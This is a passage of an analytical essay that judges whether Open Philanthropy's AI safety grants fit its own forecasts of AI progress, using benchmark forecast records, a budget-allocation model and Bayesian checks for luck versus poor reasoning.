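The evidence that the original MATH error was foreseeable is weaker. After the 2022 result, one reader argued that the 2021 forecasters should have allowed for a wider range of scores, since researchers had tried few methods on such a new test. The reader cited Lambada, an earlier language test on which scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That example was available in 2021, but the reader chose it after a similar jump on MATH. A fairer check would take every benchmark published before 2021 and count how many improved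 that quickly in their first year. If one in ten did, the forecasters should have given a score of around 50% roughly a 10% chance, and they were overconfident even if their central estimate was sensible.

On the other hand, several careful people independently made the same mistake. Steinhardt worked in the field, Samotsvety had time and money, and Lifland explained his reasoning in public. Since they all erred in the same direction, the available evidence probably didn't point clearly to the outcome, though a funder doesn't need clear evidence to give something a 10% chance.

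### Forecasters who came closer

In August 2021, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* described the next five years of AI as a story. He wrote it one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, assuming each year's events had happened before writing the next. In the story, hype about chatbots builds and revenue soon covers the cost of training them. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about having them work for longer before answering, and in 2026 AI assistants become common.

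*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) checks 35 predictions from the first three years of Kokotajlo's story. The reviewer judged 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, according to the paper's yearly counts (its printed totals don't add up to 35). The share judged right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. One of the most impressive predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. One reader noted that a model trained that year had used about 3 × 10²⁵.

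The reviewer graded informally, spending about an hour, relying mostly on intuition and changing several scores after talking to Lifland, who later wrote another AI scenario with Kokotajlo. The reviewer admired the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) counted it as a partial miss. Disagreements like this could change a few scores, but probably not the overall impression that Kokotajlo did well.

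### Testing for luck

People remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it came close, but anyone who picks out successful forecasts afterwards will include some lucky ones. Suppose 100 people make bold forecasts. Ten have real insight and a 50% chance of being right, and the other 90 are guessing and have a 10% chance. On average, five people with insight and nine guessers will be right, so someone picked out for being right has only a 36% chance (5 in 14) of having had insight.

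It helps to check a second claim by the same people. If it is independent of the first and just as hard, half of the five insightful people will get it right too, but only a tenth of the nine guessers. The chance that someone who got both right had insight rises to about 74%. A judge should therefore look for claims that could have been wrong even if the forecaster was right about how fast AI would advance. If nineteen correct predictions all follow from one good guess about language models, they are closer to one success than to nineteen.

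Kokotajlo did worse on claims about politics and industry. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He also predicted far more AI propaganda than appeared, and an internet split into separate systems for different political groups. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. His record therefore suggests insight into how language models would develop, but not general foresight about politics or industry. A funder relying on his scenario would have had better guidance for technical research than for policy.

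His reasoning also needs checking, since a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons. He told Collier that he had looked at existing models and asked what the obvious next step was. He reasoned that a model that predicts text could become a chatbot, a chatbot could write notes to itself to improve its answers, and several such models could divide up a task. Developers took roughly these steps. But he expected them to produce capable agents by training language models on games, and they mostly used coding, maths and web research. He also said that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

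The remaining check is to count the people who made similarly bold forecasts and were wrong. In 2026, Kokotajlo recalled that Amodei, another of Karnofsky's three advisers in 2016, had expected AGI to arrive by then. A judge would need a record from the time to confirm this. If the recollection is accurate, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers expected AI too soon and another was surprised by how fast it came, so the foundation could not have found the right answer just by listening to its advisers.

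Kokotajlo's scenario is still strong evidence that the broad path was foreseeable by August 2021. He worked from existing models and from trends he had seen in Cotra's research, which Open Philanthropy itself had produced. But he gave the scenario no overall probability and did not expect all of it to come true, so a funder could not have learned from it how much weight to give it.

### A bet on the Olympiad

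Yudkowsky also came closer than the tournament's participants, and unlike Kokotajlo he gave a probability. In November 2021 he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed whether AI could win Olympiad gold by 2025. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano about 8%. Christiano revised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, while Yudkowsky spent less time on his.

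Yudkowsky gave AI success twice the probability that Christiano did, so the success should double the odds that Yudkowsky's view is the better one. If AI had failed, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% divided by 84%). Christiano warned that even a doubling might be too much, because neither of them had thought about the question carefully.

Others in the discussion gave higher probabilities. One said 30%, and a play-money market on the question stood at 58% before a trader bet it down to 40%. Another reader, a former Olympiad medallist, explained how a machine might do it. Programs could already solve most geometry problems by turning them into algebra, and those problems might be worth 14 of the 42 points. The AI would then need to solve the easiest combinatorics problem and one problem in algebra or number theory, and past contests had included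 some that would be easy for machines.

These estimates from late 2021 and early 2022 were mostly higher than those the tournament's participants gave months later. They came from people who followed AI closely and chose to comment, so they may not represent researchers as a whole. But a funder who asked these people could have heard serious arguments for estimates well over 10%.

### Forecasts after the first miss

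Some forecasters learned quickly from the errors of June 2022. That July, Steinhardt published predictions for the following year and explained his reasoning. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus users did about as well. Steinhardt had correctly expected larger models to drive most of the gain on MMLU, though he forgot that developers would also train them on more data. Two results are too few to prove skill, but these forecasts were much more accurate than those for 2022.

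Some forecasters did not adjust enough. The Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated MMLU scores for a second year. In the tournament, one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against underestimating progress, but the superforecasters' final probabilities were still low.

By 2025, forecasting errors on benchmarks were much smaller. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of that year.

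| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were mostly close, except for Cybench. The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly because errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. People who answered before the announcement forecast too little progress, and those who answered afterwards forecast slightly too much.

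These forecasters looked about a year ahead, much as Hypermind's did in August 2021, so a shorter horizon doesn't explain the improvement. Who took part may explain some of it, because people who already expect fast progress are less likely to underestimate it. The organisers found most participants through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Participants also had a longer record of surprises to learn from than any funder had in 2019.

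Even this group underestimated AI's commercial success. Its median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem was also only about a third of what the group expected. A funder planning for regulation needed to forecast the public's reaction as well as test scores, since the two did not move together.

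### What benchmarks leave open

Fast progress on benchmarks does not show when transformative AI will arrive. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate. Both groups could be right about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores meant for science or the economy. Short-range accuracy also showed no link to beliefs about existential risk in the 2022 tournament.

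Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal at the Olympiad might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That is a large change, but at 40% he would still consider transformative AI by 2040 less likely than not.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates of when human-level AI will arrive had moved earlier across several methods but still differed widely. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put it in the 2030s. The latest large survey of researchers, from 2023, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the automation of all jobs. Sarma and colleagues also found that people in the same organisation often disagreed when looking at the same data.

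According to Sarma and colleagues, some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as someone who had publicly argued that it would take several decades. One crucial difference between Erdil and people who expect AGI sooner, such as Lifland, is that he considers benchmark scores weaker evidence of progress towards it.

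A critic can therefore say that most forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests between 2022 and 2025. It is too early to say how far off Open Philanthropy's dates for transformative AI were. Cotra's original median of about 2050 will have been close if human-level AI arrives around 2047, the survey's median, but more than a decade late if it arrives in the 2030s.

### Separate answers for 2016, 2020 and late 2022

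In 2016, researchers had a reasonable idea of how quickly AI would master particular tasks. Grace and colleagues asked them that year when AI would be able to do things such as transcribe speech or write a hit song. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* (2023) compares their answers with what AI could do by February 2023. The forecasts implied that AI would have reached nine of the milestones by then, and it had reached ten. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.21. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Making all the dates later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making them earlier by the same factor, to 0.29.

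The margin over guessing is small, and it depends on disputed judgements, such as whether AI could write a good school essay. Counting that one as achieved moves the score to 0.24. Researchers surveyed in 2022 also thought some tasks were years away when AI had already done them or would do them within months, so the 2016 group may have been partly lucky. Even so, its answers show that experts in 2016 expected AI to progress. The earlier Müller and Bostrom survey put the chance of human-level AI by 2024 at 10%. Taken at face value, that made advances at least as dramatic as those of 2022 to 2025 foreseeable by the 10% standard, though nobody in 2016 had good evidence that the advances would come from language models.

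That evidence arrived in 2020 with scaling laws and GPT-3, and by the end of 2021 Kokotajlo had described where it could lead. At that point, forecasters should have given widely used chatbots and early AI agents by 2025 well over a 10% chance. Olympiad gold was less clear, since Christiano put its probability just under 10% and Yudkowsky put it higher. The speed of progress on the MATH benchmark surprised almost everyone who had made a forecast.

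By late 2022, rapid progress on benchmarks was clearly foreseeable. The June results had shown that earlier forecasts underestimated the pace, and Steinhardt and Metaculus users had already published better ones. A funder that kept its old expectations that autumn had much less excuse than one that held them in 2019, and could have reviewed its grants in response to the forecasting error.

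## Check the allocation against the funder's own probabilities

In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Karnofsky compared a funder to a financial trader, who cares a lot about which shares to buy and which risks to hedge but puts much less effort into forecasting exact prices. Even if a funder's forecasts were poor, a judge can check whether it allocated its money according to them.

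The simplest check compares the share of money a funder spent on each scenario with the probability it gave that scenario. A funder who gave early AI a 10% chance would put 10% of its money into work that would be ready in time. That rule makes sense only if a dollar does as much good whether AI comes early or late, and if no grant is useful in both cases. AI safety funders had reasons to doubt both assumptions before they made most of their grants.

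### What funders could have read by 2016

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers which work to do first when a danger is probably decades away. Research on a specific danger is often misdirected if it starts too soon, because nobody can see clearly which problems will matter or what tools people will have. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it could cut the value of such research to less than a tenth of what it would be later. Other work, such as training people or recruiting supporters who will recruit others, benefits from an early start. He thought an hour of movement-building could produce a hundred hours of later work.

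Ord concluded that people should mostly build up the field over the next decade and leave most direct research until later. This is close to what Open Philanthropy later did. But he reasoned from the median dates in an expert survey, and so assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. A funder who read only this essay might well have made the mistake that critics describe, planning for the median date and neglecting the chance of a much earlier one.

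*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) compares AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in twenty to seventy years. Only people already working on the problem can prepare for early AI, whereas many more people will have time to prepare for late AI. If each extra year of work achieves less than the one before, a year spent on the neglected early case will achieve more than a year spent on the late one.

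To see whether this outweighed the lower probability of early AI, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that late AI would have received ten times as much work by the time it arrived. Multiplying these three numbers makes extra work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late AI.

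Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts more work later, so that effort on both problems keeps growing exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much as early AI, which made work on early AI 0.66 times as valuable as work on late AI. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models, and thought they weakly supported doing more about early AI.

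Open Philanthropy almost certainly knew this argument. Cotton-Barratt thanks Dewey, who was working for the foundation by 2017, for discussing the topic and commenting on drafts.

### A model of the split

Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget between short-horizon work, which helps only if AI comes early, and long-horizon work, which helps only if AI comes late. Let *p* be the probability of early AI, and let *f* now be the share of the budget for short-horizon work. *Leverage*, or *L*, is how much more a dollar achieves if AI comes early than if it comes late.

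The model also needs a rule for how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the money spent, so going from $1 million to $2 million raises it as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. This suits a problem that might be easy or thousands of times harder, because each doubling of effort then has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it.

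With logarithmic returns in both cases, the expected value of the portfolio is

*V* = *pL* ln(*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

Moving a little more money into short-horizon work gains *pL*/*f* per dollar and loses (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). At the best split the gain and the loss are equal, since otherwise the funder could do better by moving money one way or the other. Solving for *f* gives

*f* = *pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

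Short-horizon work should get a share of the money equal to early AI's share of the stakes. If *p* is 10% and *L* is 3, the stakes are 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for early AI and 0.9 for late AI, so short-horizon work should get 0.3 out of 1.2, or 25%.

These inputs are invented, although 10% was also Karnofsky's minimum in 2016. If *p* stays at 10%, the best share for short-horizon work is 10% when *L* is 1, as under the simple percentage rule, and 50% when *L* is 9. If *p* is 50% and *L* is 3, the best share is 75%.

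The formula partly supports the critics' demand for consistency. Karnofsky gave the cause high priority partly because of the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, so some of the budget existed because of that chance. If the two kinds of work are separate, a similar share should have gone to work that would be ready in time.

### When field-building also helps early

Dewey argued in 2017 that field-building was among the best ways to prepare for early AI as well as late AI. Suppose he was half right, so that each long-horizon dollar is worth a full dollar if AI comes late and 50 cents if it comes early. The share of the budget that counts towards early AI is then *f* + (1 − *f*)/2, or (1 + *f*)/2, where *f* is the short-horizon share. Moving a dollar from long-horizon to short-horizon work adds only 50 cents of value if AI comes early, because the dollar was already worth 50 cents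 in that case.

The gain from moving money is now *pL*/(1 + *f*), while the loss is still (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Setting them equal gives

*f* = (*pL* − (1 − *p*)) / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *L* at 3, this comes to −50%. A funder can't spend a negative amount, so the best share for purely short-horizon work falls from 25% to zero. With *p* at 50% and the same *L*, the best share falls from 75% to 50%.

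Early AI should still get the same amount of useful work, but field-building already supplies some of it. In the 10% case, early AI should get 25 cents of useful work from every dollar, and a portfolio made up entirely of field-building provides 50. In the 50% case, it should get 75 cents. A funder can reach that by spending half the budget on short-horizon work, which provides 50 cents, and half on field-building, which provides the other 25.

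The same reasoning works for any amount of overlap. Purely short-horizon grants are worth making only if early AI deserves a larger share of the budget than it already gets through field-building. A funder who takes a 10% chance of early AI seriously can therefore reasonably make no short-horizon grants.

However, a funder relying on this argument needs reason to think the overlap is large. Cotton-Barratt thought that encouraging people to go into AI safety could take decades to produce benefits. He leaned towards "a portfolio of separate efforts" over a single strategy meant to handle both cases. Dewey was much more confident about field-building in technical research than in policy, which later received most of the money.

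Theoretical research might help even if AI comes early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could give unfinished research plans to AI systems that could continue them. MIRI's theoretical work would then have some value, if the AI systems were good enough at research and people could trust the results. But a judge should not credit a funder with this reasoning unless the funder used it at the time.

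### Comparing the model with the real grants

Of the money Open Philanthropy gave its six main recipients, only OpenAI's $30 million (17%) was classed as purely short-horizon. Whether 17% was too little depends on *p*, *L*, and how much field-building helps if AI comes early. The table shows how the answer changes, again using invented values of *p* and *L*.

| Chance of early AI (*p*) | Leverage (*L*) | Best short-horizon share if field-building is no help early | Cost of choosing 17% instead | Early value of a field-building dollar at which 17% is enough |
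|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 2% | None needed |
| 10% | 3 | 25% | 2% | About 10 cents |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 24% | About 40 cents |
| 40% | 3 | 67% | 45% | About 60 cents |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 55% | About 70 cents |

The cost is the share of its budget that a perfectly divided portfolio could lose and still do as well as the real one. In the second row the cost is only 2%, even though the best share is well above 17%, because moderate departures from the best split do little harm. A critic therefore needs to show that the grants were far from the best split.

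If *p* is 10% and *L* is 3, the grants look reasonable under either classification. Treating all field-building as long-horizon work leaves a mismatch of eight percentage points, which reduces the portfolio's value about as much as losing $3 million of the $173 million would. If at least a tenth of field-building's value comes early, there is no shortfall. CSET planned to brief officials from the start, so a tenth seems a modest assumption.

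The mismatch becomes serious if *p* or *L* was much higher and field-building was slow. With *L* at 9, a critic would have to show that a dollar of field-building was worth less than about 40 cents in the early case. With *p* at 40% and *L* at 3, the critic would only have to show that it was worth less than about 60 cents. That row is relevant to the later grants because Karnofsky considered 40% a reasonable estimate in 2021.

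The grants from 2018 to 2021 are also harder to defend because the OpenAI grant dates from 2017 and so isn't among them. The six recipients got about $131 million in those years, none of it for purely short-horizon work. Those awards fit a 10% chance and an *L* of 3 only if a field-building dollar was worth at least 25 cents in the early scenario, or 67 cents at a 40% chance. A full list of grants might show a smaller gap, because the OpenAI grant was still running for part of this period and the foundation began funding Redwood Research in 2021.

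Karnofsky's 10% covered a twenty-year period, but short-horizon work pays off within ten to fifteen years. Judging the 2016 grants requires the probability that AI would arrive before the slower work paid off, which may have been below 10%. By 2021, the end of Karnofsky's period in 2036 was only fifteen years away, so the two periods matched much better.

### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and the same is true here. With *p* at 10%, *L* at 3 and no overlap, the best short-horizon share is 25% under logarithmic returns. If benefits rise with the square root of spending, so that quadrupling the money doubles the benefit, the best share is only 10%. If returns diminish faster than logarithmically, so that each doubling of the money halves the remaining distance to the best possible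 result, it is 37%. The actual share of 17% would be too high under the square-root assumption and too low under the other two.

All three rules make the first dollar the most useful, but some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose preparing for early AI takes at least 40% of the budget to have any effect. Spending 25% would then waste the money, so the funder should spend either nothing or at least 40% on it.

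Cook and Corlouer (2022) used a smoother version of this idea in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder should spend quickly to reach the steep section if it is within reach, but rushing achieves little if it is out of reach whatever the funder does.

Cook and Corlouer also found that a funder should sometimes spend heavily immediately, even if the median date for AGI is 2050. This can happen when influence over AI developers fades or becomes expensive quickly, and research is a poor substitute for it. Their argument could support a grant like the one to OpenAI, but they published it in October 2022, so funders could not have relied on it for earlier decisions.

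### Too few projects, or too much money held back

In the model, a funder can always find good short-horizon projects. Karnofsky saw few projects ready for funding in 2016, and Cook and Corlouer still described funders in 2022 as short of scalable, high-return projects and of people to assess them. If good short-horizon projects could absorb only 10% of the budget, a funder aiming for 25% would do better to stop at 10% than to fund bad ones.

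A shortage of projects only partly excuses a low allocation, because funders can help create projects. With the same inputs, being stuck at 10% when the best share is 25% is as bad as losing almost 9% of the budget. The funder could therefore justify spending up to that much on founding organisations or recruiting people if this removed the shortage. A judge should look for evidence that the funder tried, such as calls for proposals, attempts to recruit founders, or notes on projects it had turned down.

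The model also leaves out the money that funders saved. Funders can often delay spending on late AI, but their spending on early AI has to produce results before AI arrives. By this reasoning, a funder that can save should put a larger share of its current grants into early AI than the formula suggests. However, Ord's argument supports funding late AI now as well, because a field that needs decades to grow has to start early.

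Cook and Corlouer thought that funders were saving too much. They estimated that the community concerned with AI risk was spending at most 3% of its capital a year, and recommended at least 5%, rising to 35% if AGI was likely to come soon and be hard to make safe. Even with a median AGI date of 2050, they recommended spending between about 5% and 15% a year in the 2020s. If they were right, the low level of spending may have mattered more than its allocation.

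These recommendations depend on weak inputs. Cook reported spending "at least five minutes" estimating each input, and sometimes no more. The estimate of available wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune collapsed a month later. Funders before 2022 also had published arguments for patience, since research in 2020 had emphasised investing money to spend more later.

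Saved money can also be useful if AI comes early. Cook and Corlouer considered a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when funders know it is coming. The best plan was worth 36% more when funders could spend 10% of their money in the last six months than when they had no alarm. A funder who expected such a warning had some reason to save money, but would also have needed a plan for spending it quickly.

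### How much more a dollar does if AI comes early

Leverage is the hardest input to check because nobody can observe it. Cotton-Barratt's estimates are the best place to start, since funders could have read them before 2016. With the probabilities removed, extra work on early AI is worth 15 times as much as extra work on late AI in his first model, and 3 times as much in the growth model, based on his medians. If we use these loosely as values of *L*, with *p* at 10%, the best short-horizon share without overlap is 62% under the first model and 25% under the growth model.

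The median doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. In the first model, combining the lowest answers gives an *L* of 0.7, and combining the highest gives 90. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He suggested that having people share their reasons might be an easy way to narrow the range, so a funder could have learned more this way before committing tens of millions of dollars.

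Estimating how much money other donors will provide later can make *L* less of a guess. Suppose a dollar is equally powerful whether AI comes early or late, but later donors will add *g* times the funder's budget if it comes late. The best short-horizon share is then *p*(1 + *g*), up to 100%. If *p* is 10% and later donations are 1.5 times the budget, the share is 25%, the same as with an *L* of 3. If later donations are nine times the budget, the funder should spend everything on early AI and leave late AI to the other donors.

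This calculation assumes the later money will come whatever the funder does. If it will come only because someone built the field first, the funder can't leave late AI to others. Open Philanthropy was watching for new donors, at least informally. Dewey said in 2017 that growing interest in AGI could have made the area much more crowded over the previous year, but that few other funders had arrived. He saw this as a reason for the foundation to keep AI a high priority. His remark doesn't show how much money he expected others to bring over the following decades.

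People still disagree about whether work has more leverage if AI arrives early. *Timelines to what?*, a post in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, values work three times as much if the key decisions about AI come before 2029 as if they come between 2029 and 2036. This raises the weight on the years before 2029 from 15% to about 44%. The multiplier comes from a 2024 survey of the foundation's staff that asked a slightly different question, and the post says it may be "totally wrong". It happens to match the *L* of 3 used here, but it can't show what leverage was in 2016.

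Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a different answer for funders. It compares scenarios in which AI research is automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and finds that people who can immediately start working to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage in the 2027 scenario. Funders probably have more in the 2035 scenario, because new projects and researchers take time to absorb large sums. It also argues that preventing a takeover may be worth more if AI comes later, since society would have had more time to prepare for AI's other dangers.

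The argument about absorbing money applies less to earlier grants. Forethought was considering tens of billions of dollars and a deadline about two years away, while funders in 2016 had far less money to give and were looking up to twenty years ahead. But if *L* was as low as 0.5, the best short-horizon share at a 10% chance of early AI would have been about 5%, and the actual portfolio would have spent too much on early AI.

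### Why a hedged portfolio looks wrong afterwards

Suppose a funder with $100 million follows the formula and puts $25 million into short-horizon work. If AI comes early, the other $75 million will have funded work that was too slow. If it comes late, the $25 million will have funded preparation for an early arrival that didn't happen. Either way, a critic can point to a large sum that would have done more good elsewhere.

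Someone who already knows when AI arrived is setting *p* to 100% or 0% in the formula. At 100%, *f* becomes *L*/*L*, so the best portfolio is entirely short-horizon, and at 0% it is entirely long-horizon. This is true for any value of *L*. It is also true when field-building has half value, because a short-horizon dollar still does twice as much if AI comes early. Every portfolio split between the two horizons therefore looks badly divided afterwards, including the one that was best when the funder chose it.

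If the funder gives early AI a 10% chance, it should expect a 90% chance of hearing later that it wasted its short-horizon grants. Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that if early AI has a 1% chance and doesn't arrive, people will usually look back and think the chance was far lower, perhaps close to zero. He suspected that fear of looking silly pushed people away from preparing for early AI. If he was right, the prospect of being judged with hindsight may have contributed to the neglect that critics now complain about.

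Minimising the worst possible regret would not have solved the problem, because it ignores the probabilities. If *L* is 1, a funder with that goal should split the money evenly whether early AI has a 50% chance or a 1% chance. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong (2026)* lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact as a common mistake.

A judge can instead run the formula backwards to find the probability a critic is assuming. A critic who says that a funder should have put 90% of its money into short-horizon work, with *L* at 3 and no overlap, implies that the funder should have given early AI a 75% chance. If field-building has half its value early, the implied chance rises to 86%. Both are far above Karnofsky's upper limit of 50% in 2021, so the critic would need evidence from that time that his estimate should have been much higher.

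## Separate bad luck from bad reasoning

One outcome rarely proves much about the person who forecast it. Suppose a funder gave early AI a 10% chance and a critic gave it 50%. If AI comes early, that favours the critic's forecast by 5 to 1 (50% against 10%). If it doesn't, that favours the funder's forecast by 1.8 to 1 (90% against 50%).

An observer might start with a 20% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 4, that the funder forecast poorly, meaning that the evidence supported the critic's figure. An early arrival multiplies those odds by five, to 5 to 4, or about 56%. The table repeats the calculation for a more cautious critic and a bolder one.

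| Critic's probability of early AI | Suspicion if AI comes early | Suspicion if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 18% |
| 50% | 56% | 12% |
| 90% | 69% | 3% |

A critic can claim one of these rows only if they named a number. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant estimated Yudkowsky's median date for AI killing everyone as 2028 to 2030, based on his half-serious bet with Caplan and a December 2022 tweet about whether children conceived then would live to see kindergarten. On that reading, Yudkowsky beats Cotra if AI that could replace humanity arrives before 2037, which the participant thought about 55% likely. Yudkowsky replied that he had held that nobody knew the date, and had said only which way Cotra was wrong. That position is respectable, but it earns less credit than a number would have because it ruled out fewer outcomes.

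Karnofsky's 10% estimate for transformative AI covered the years to 2036, so the outcome isn't known yet. He now puts the chance of it arriving by then above 50%. At exactly 50%, the observer's suspicion of bad reasoning is halfway between the 56% and 12% for the two possible outcomes, or about 34%. That figure is rough, but it is far too low to conclude that the reasoning was bad.

The calculation also goes wrong if a critic counts the same surprise several times. Three grants that all came too late because AI came earlier than expected are one observation. A critic who treats them as three multiplies the odds by five three times instead of once, which raises the 20% suspicion to 97% instead of 56%.

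Even if the 56% were correct, it would apply only to the funder's number, not to how the funder reached it. A careful person can get 10% from misleading evidence and a careless one can guess 50%, so to tell them apart, a judge needs evidence of how the funder decided.

### How the foundation reached its decisions

A funder that reasons well considers other uses for its money, lets dissent change its plans, investigates cheaply before making expensive commitments, revises its views promptly and checks its own predictions. Open Philanthropy left some evidence on each point.

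On alternatives, Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the foundation's AI governance grants. He asked whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or push AI development into countries with lower standards, and whether faster AI progress would help or harm. Because the foundation could not answer such questions, it gave grantees a lot of freedom and funded people who disagreed with each other. This diversified its grants across ideas about AI risk but not across possible arrival dates for advanced AI, because people who disagree about regulation can all be doing work that needs fifteen years.

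The evidence on whether dissent influenced the foundation is mixed. It increased its support for MIRI in 2017 after one outside reviewer praised work that most of its advisers doubted, so a minority view did affect its funding. On timelines, both sides cite an essay contest the foundation ran in 2023. Berger and Oehlsen point out that the top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged the foundation's views, while Yudkowsky complains that all the prizes went to arguments for later AI or lower risk. The contest should count for neither side, because it came after ChatGPT and Yudkowsky himself had ruled out evidence from that period.

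The foundation did make cheap inquiries. In 2019 it commissioned a set of AI forecasts. The share of that project done by Hypermind, a forecasting company, cost $121,124, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, a copy of the grant record. That is about 0.2% of what the six main recipients were awarded that year. Steinhardt has since said that the foundation also paid for his 2021 contest. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He found it hard to learn much, partly because most of the old forecasts were too vague to score.

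These inquiries show effort, but they mostly covered things that are easy to count. The Hypermind contract covered hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic impact. The foundation would have learned more about its grants by asking how soon a new policy institute or doctoral programme becomes useful, but there is no sign that it commissioned such a study.

Cotra revised her forecast fairly quickly, moving her median ten years earlier within two years of releasing her report and before ChatGPT came out. A full update would also change the grant budget, and a judge would need the budgets from the second half of 2022 to see whether that happened.

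### The predictions staff scored

Muehlhauser (2016) acknowledged in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that the foundation's grants depended crucially on uncertain, subjective judgements. Staff could attach predictions to the internal write-up of each grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would reach a milestone within a year. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed the results. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false.

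The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would earn. The staff were well calibrated, so events they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. They were much worse at resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Resolution took 0.037 off the score, out of a possible 0.25, and miscalibration added only about 0.004.

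Staff called eight events more than 90% likely, and only slightly more than half of them happened. With so few events, a couple of surprises could account for the low rate.

Grant predictions help in judging a funder because many of them don't depend on when AI arrives. Whether a grantee hires three analysts by next summer is a separate test of the funder's judgement, and hundreds of such tests can provide evidence that a single arrival date can't. However, Prieto's figures cover all the foundation's causes, including vaccines and hen welfare. Staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes, usually scored their own, and had left 487 overdue ones unscored. Only 13% of the predictions were about outcomes four or more years away.

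The review is therefore decent evidence that the foundation's staff knew the limits of their knowledge, but weak evidence about its AI grants. Publishing separate scores for the predictions about those grants would help. So would knowing how much the predictions influenced decisions, since Prieto has said he thought decision-makers treated them as just one piece of evidence.

### Yudkowsky's charge

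On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky asked readers of two forums to refute a claim he had been making in private. He believed Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected AI in about thirty years or more, had put the chance of it ruining humanity below 10%, and had let these beliefs determine what they funded. To refute this, readers had to show that people who expected AI sooner or feared it more had steered substantial funding before ChatGPT, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count it as a refutation that staff had discussed other views, or that the foundation had publicly given AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

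Yudkowsky cited Cotra's report as an example of a bad timeline, and a report by Joe Carlsmith, then also at the foundation, as an example of a bad risk estimate. Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by dividing the danger into stages and multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky considers this a fallacy, because a long enough chain makes almost anything look unlikely. For example, six stages at 60% each multiply to less than 5%.

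People with inside knowledge disagreed about what the foundation had believed. A researcher who had worked at CHAI, one of its grantees, thought "30 years and 10%" was a fair summary of its views in about 2020. Buck Shlegeris, who co-founded another grantee, Redwood Research, recalled that many of the foundation's staff had shorter timelines and that most of those working on AI risk grants thought Carlsmith's figure was too low. In August 2022, Karnofsky published a range for the risk of an AI takeover with an upper end above 50%.

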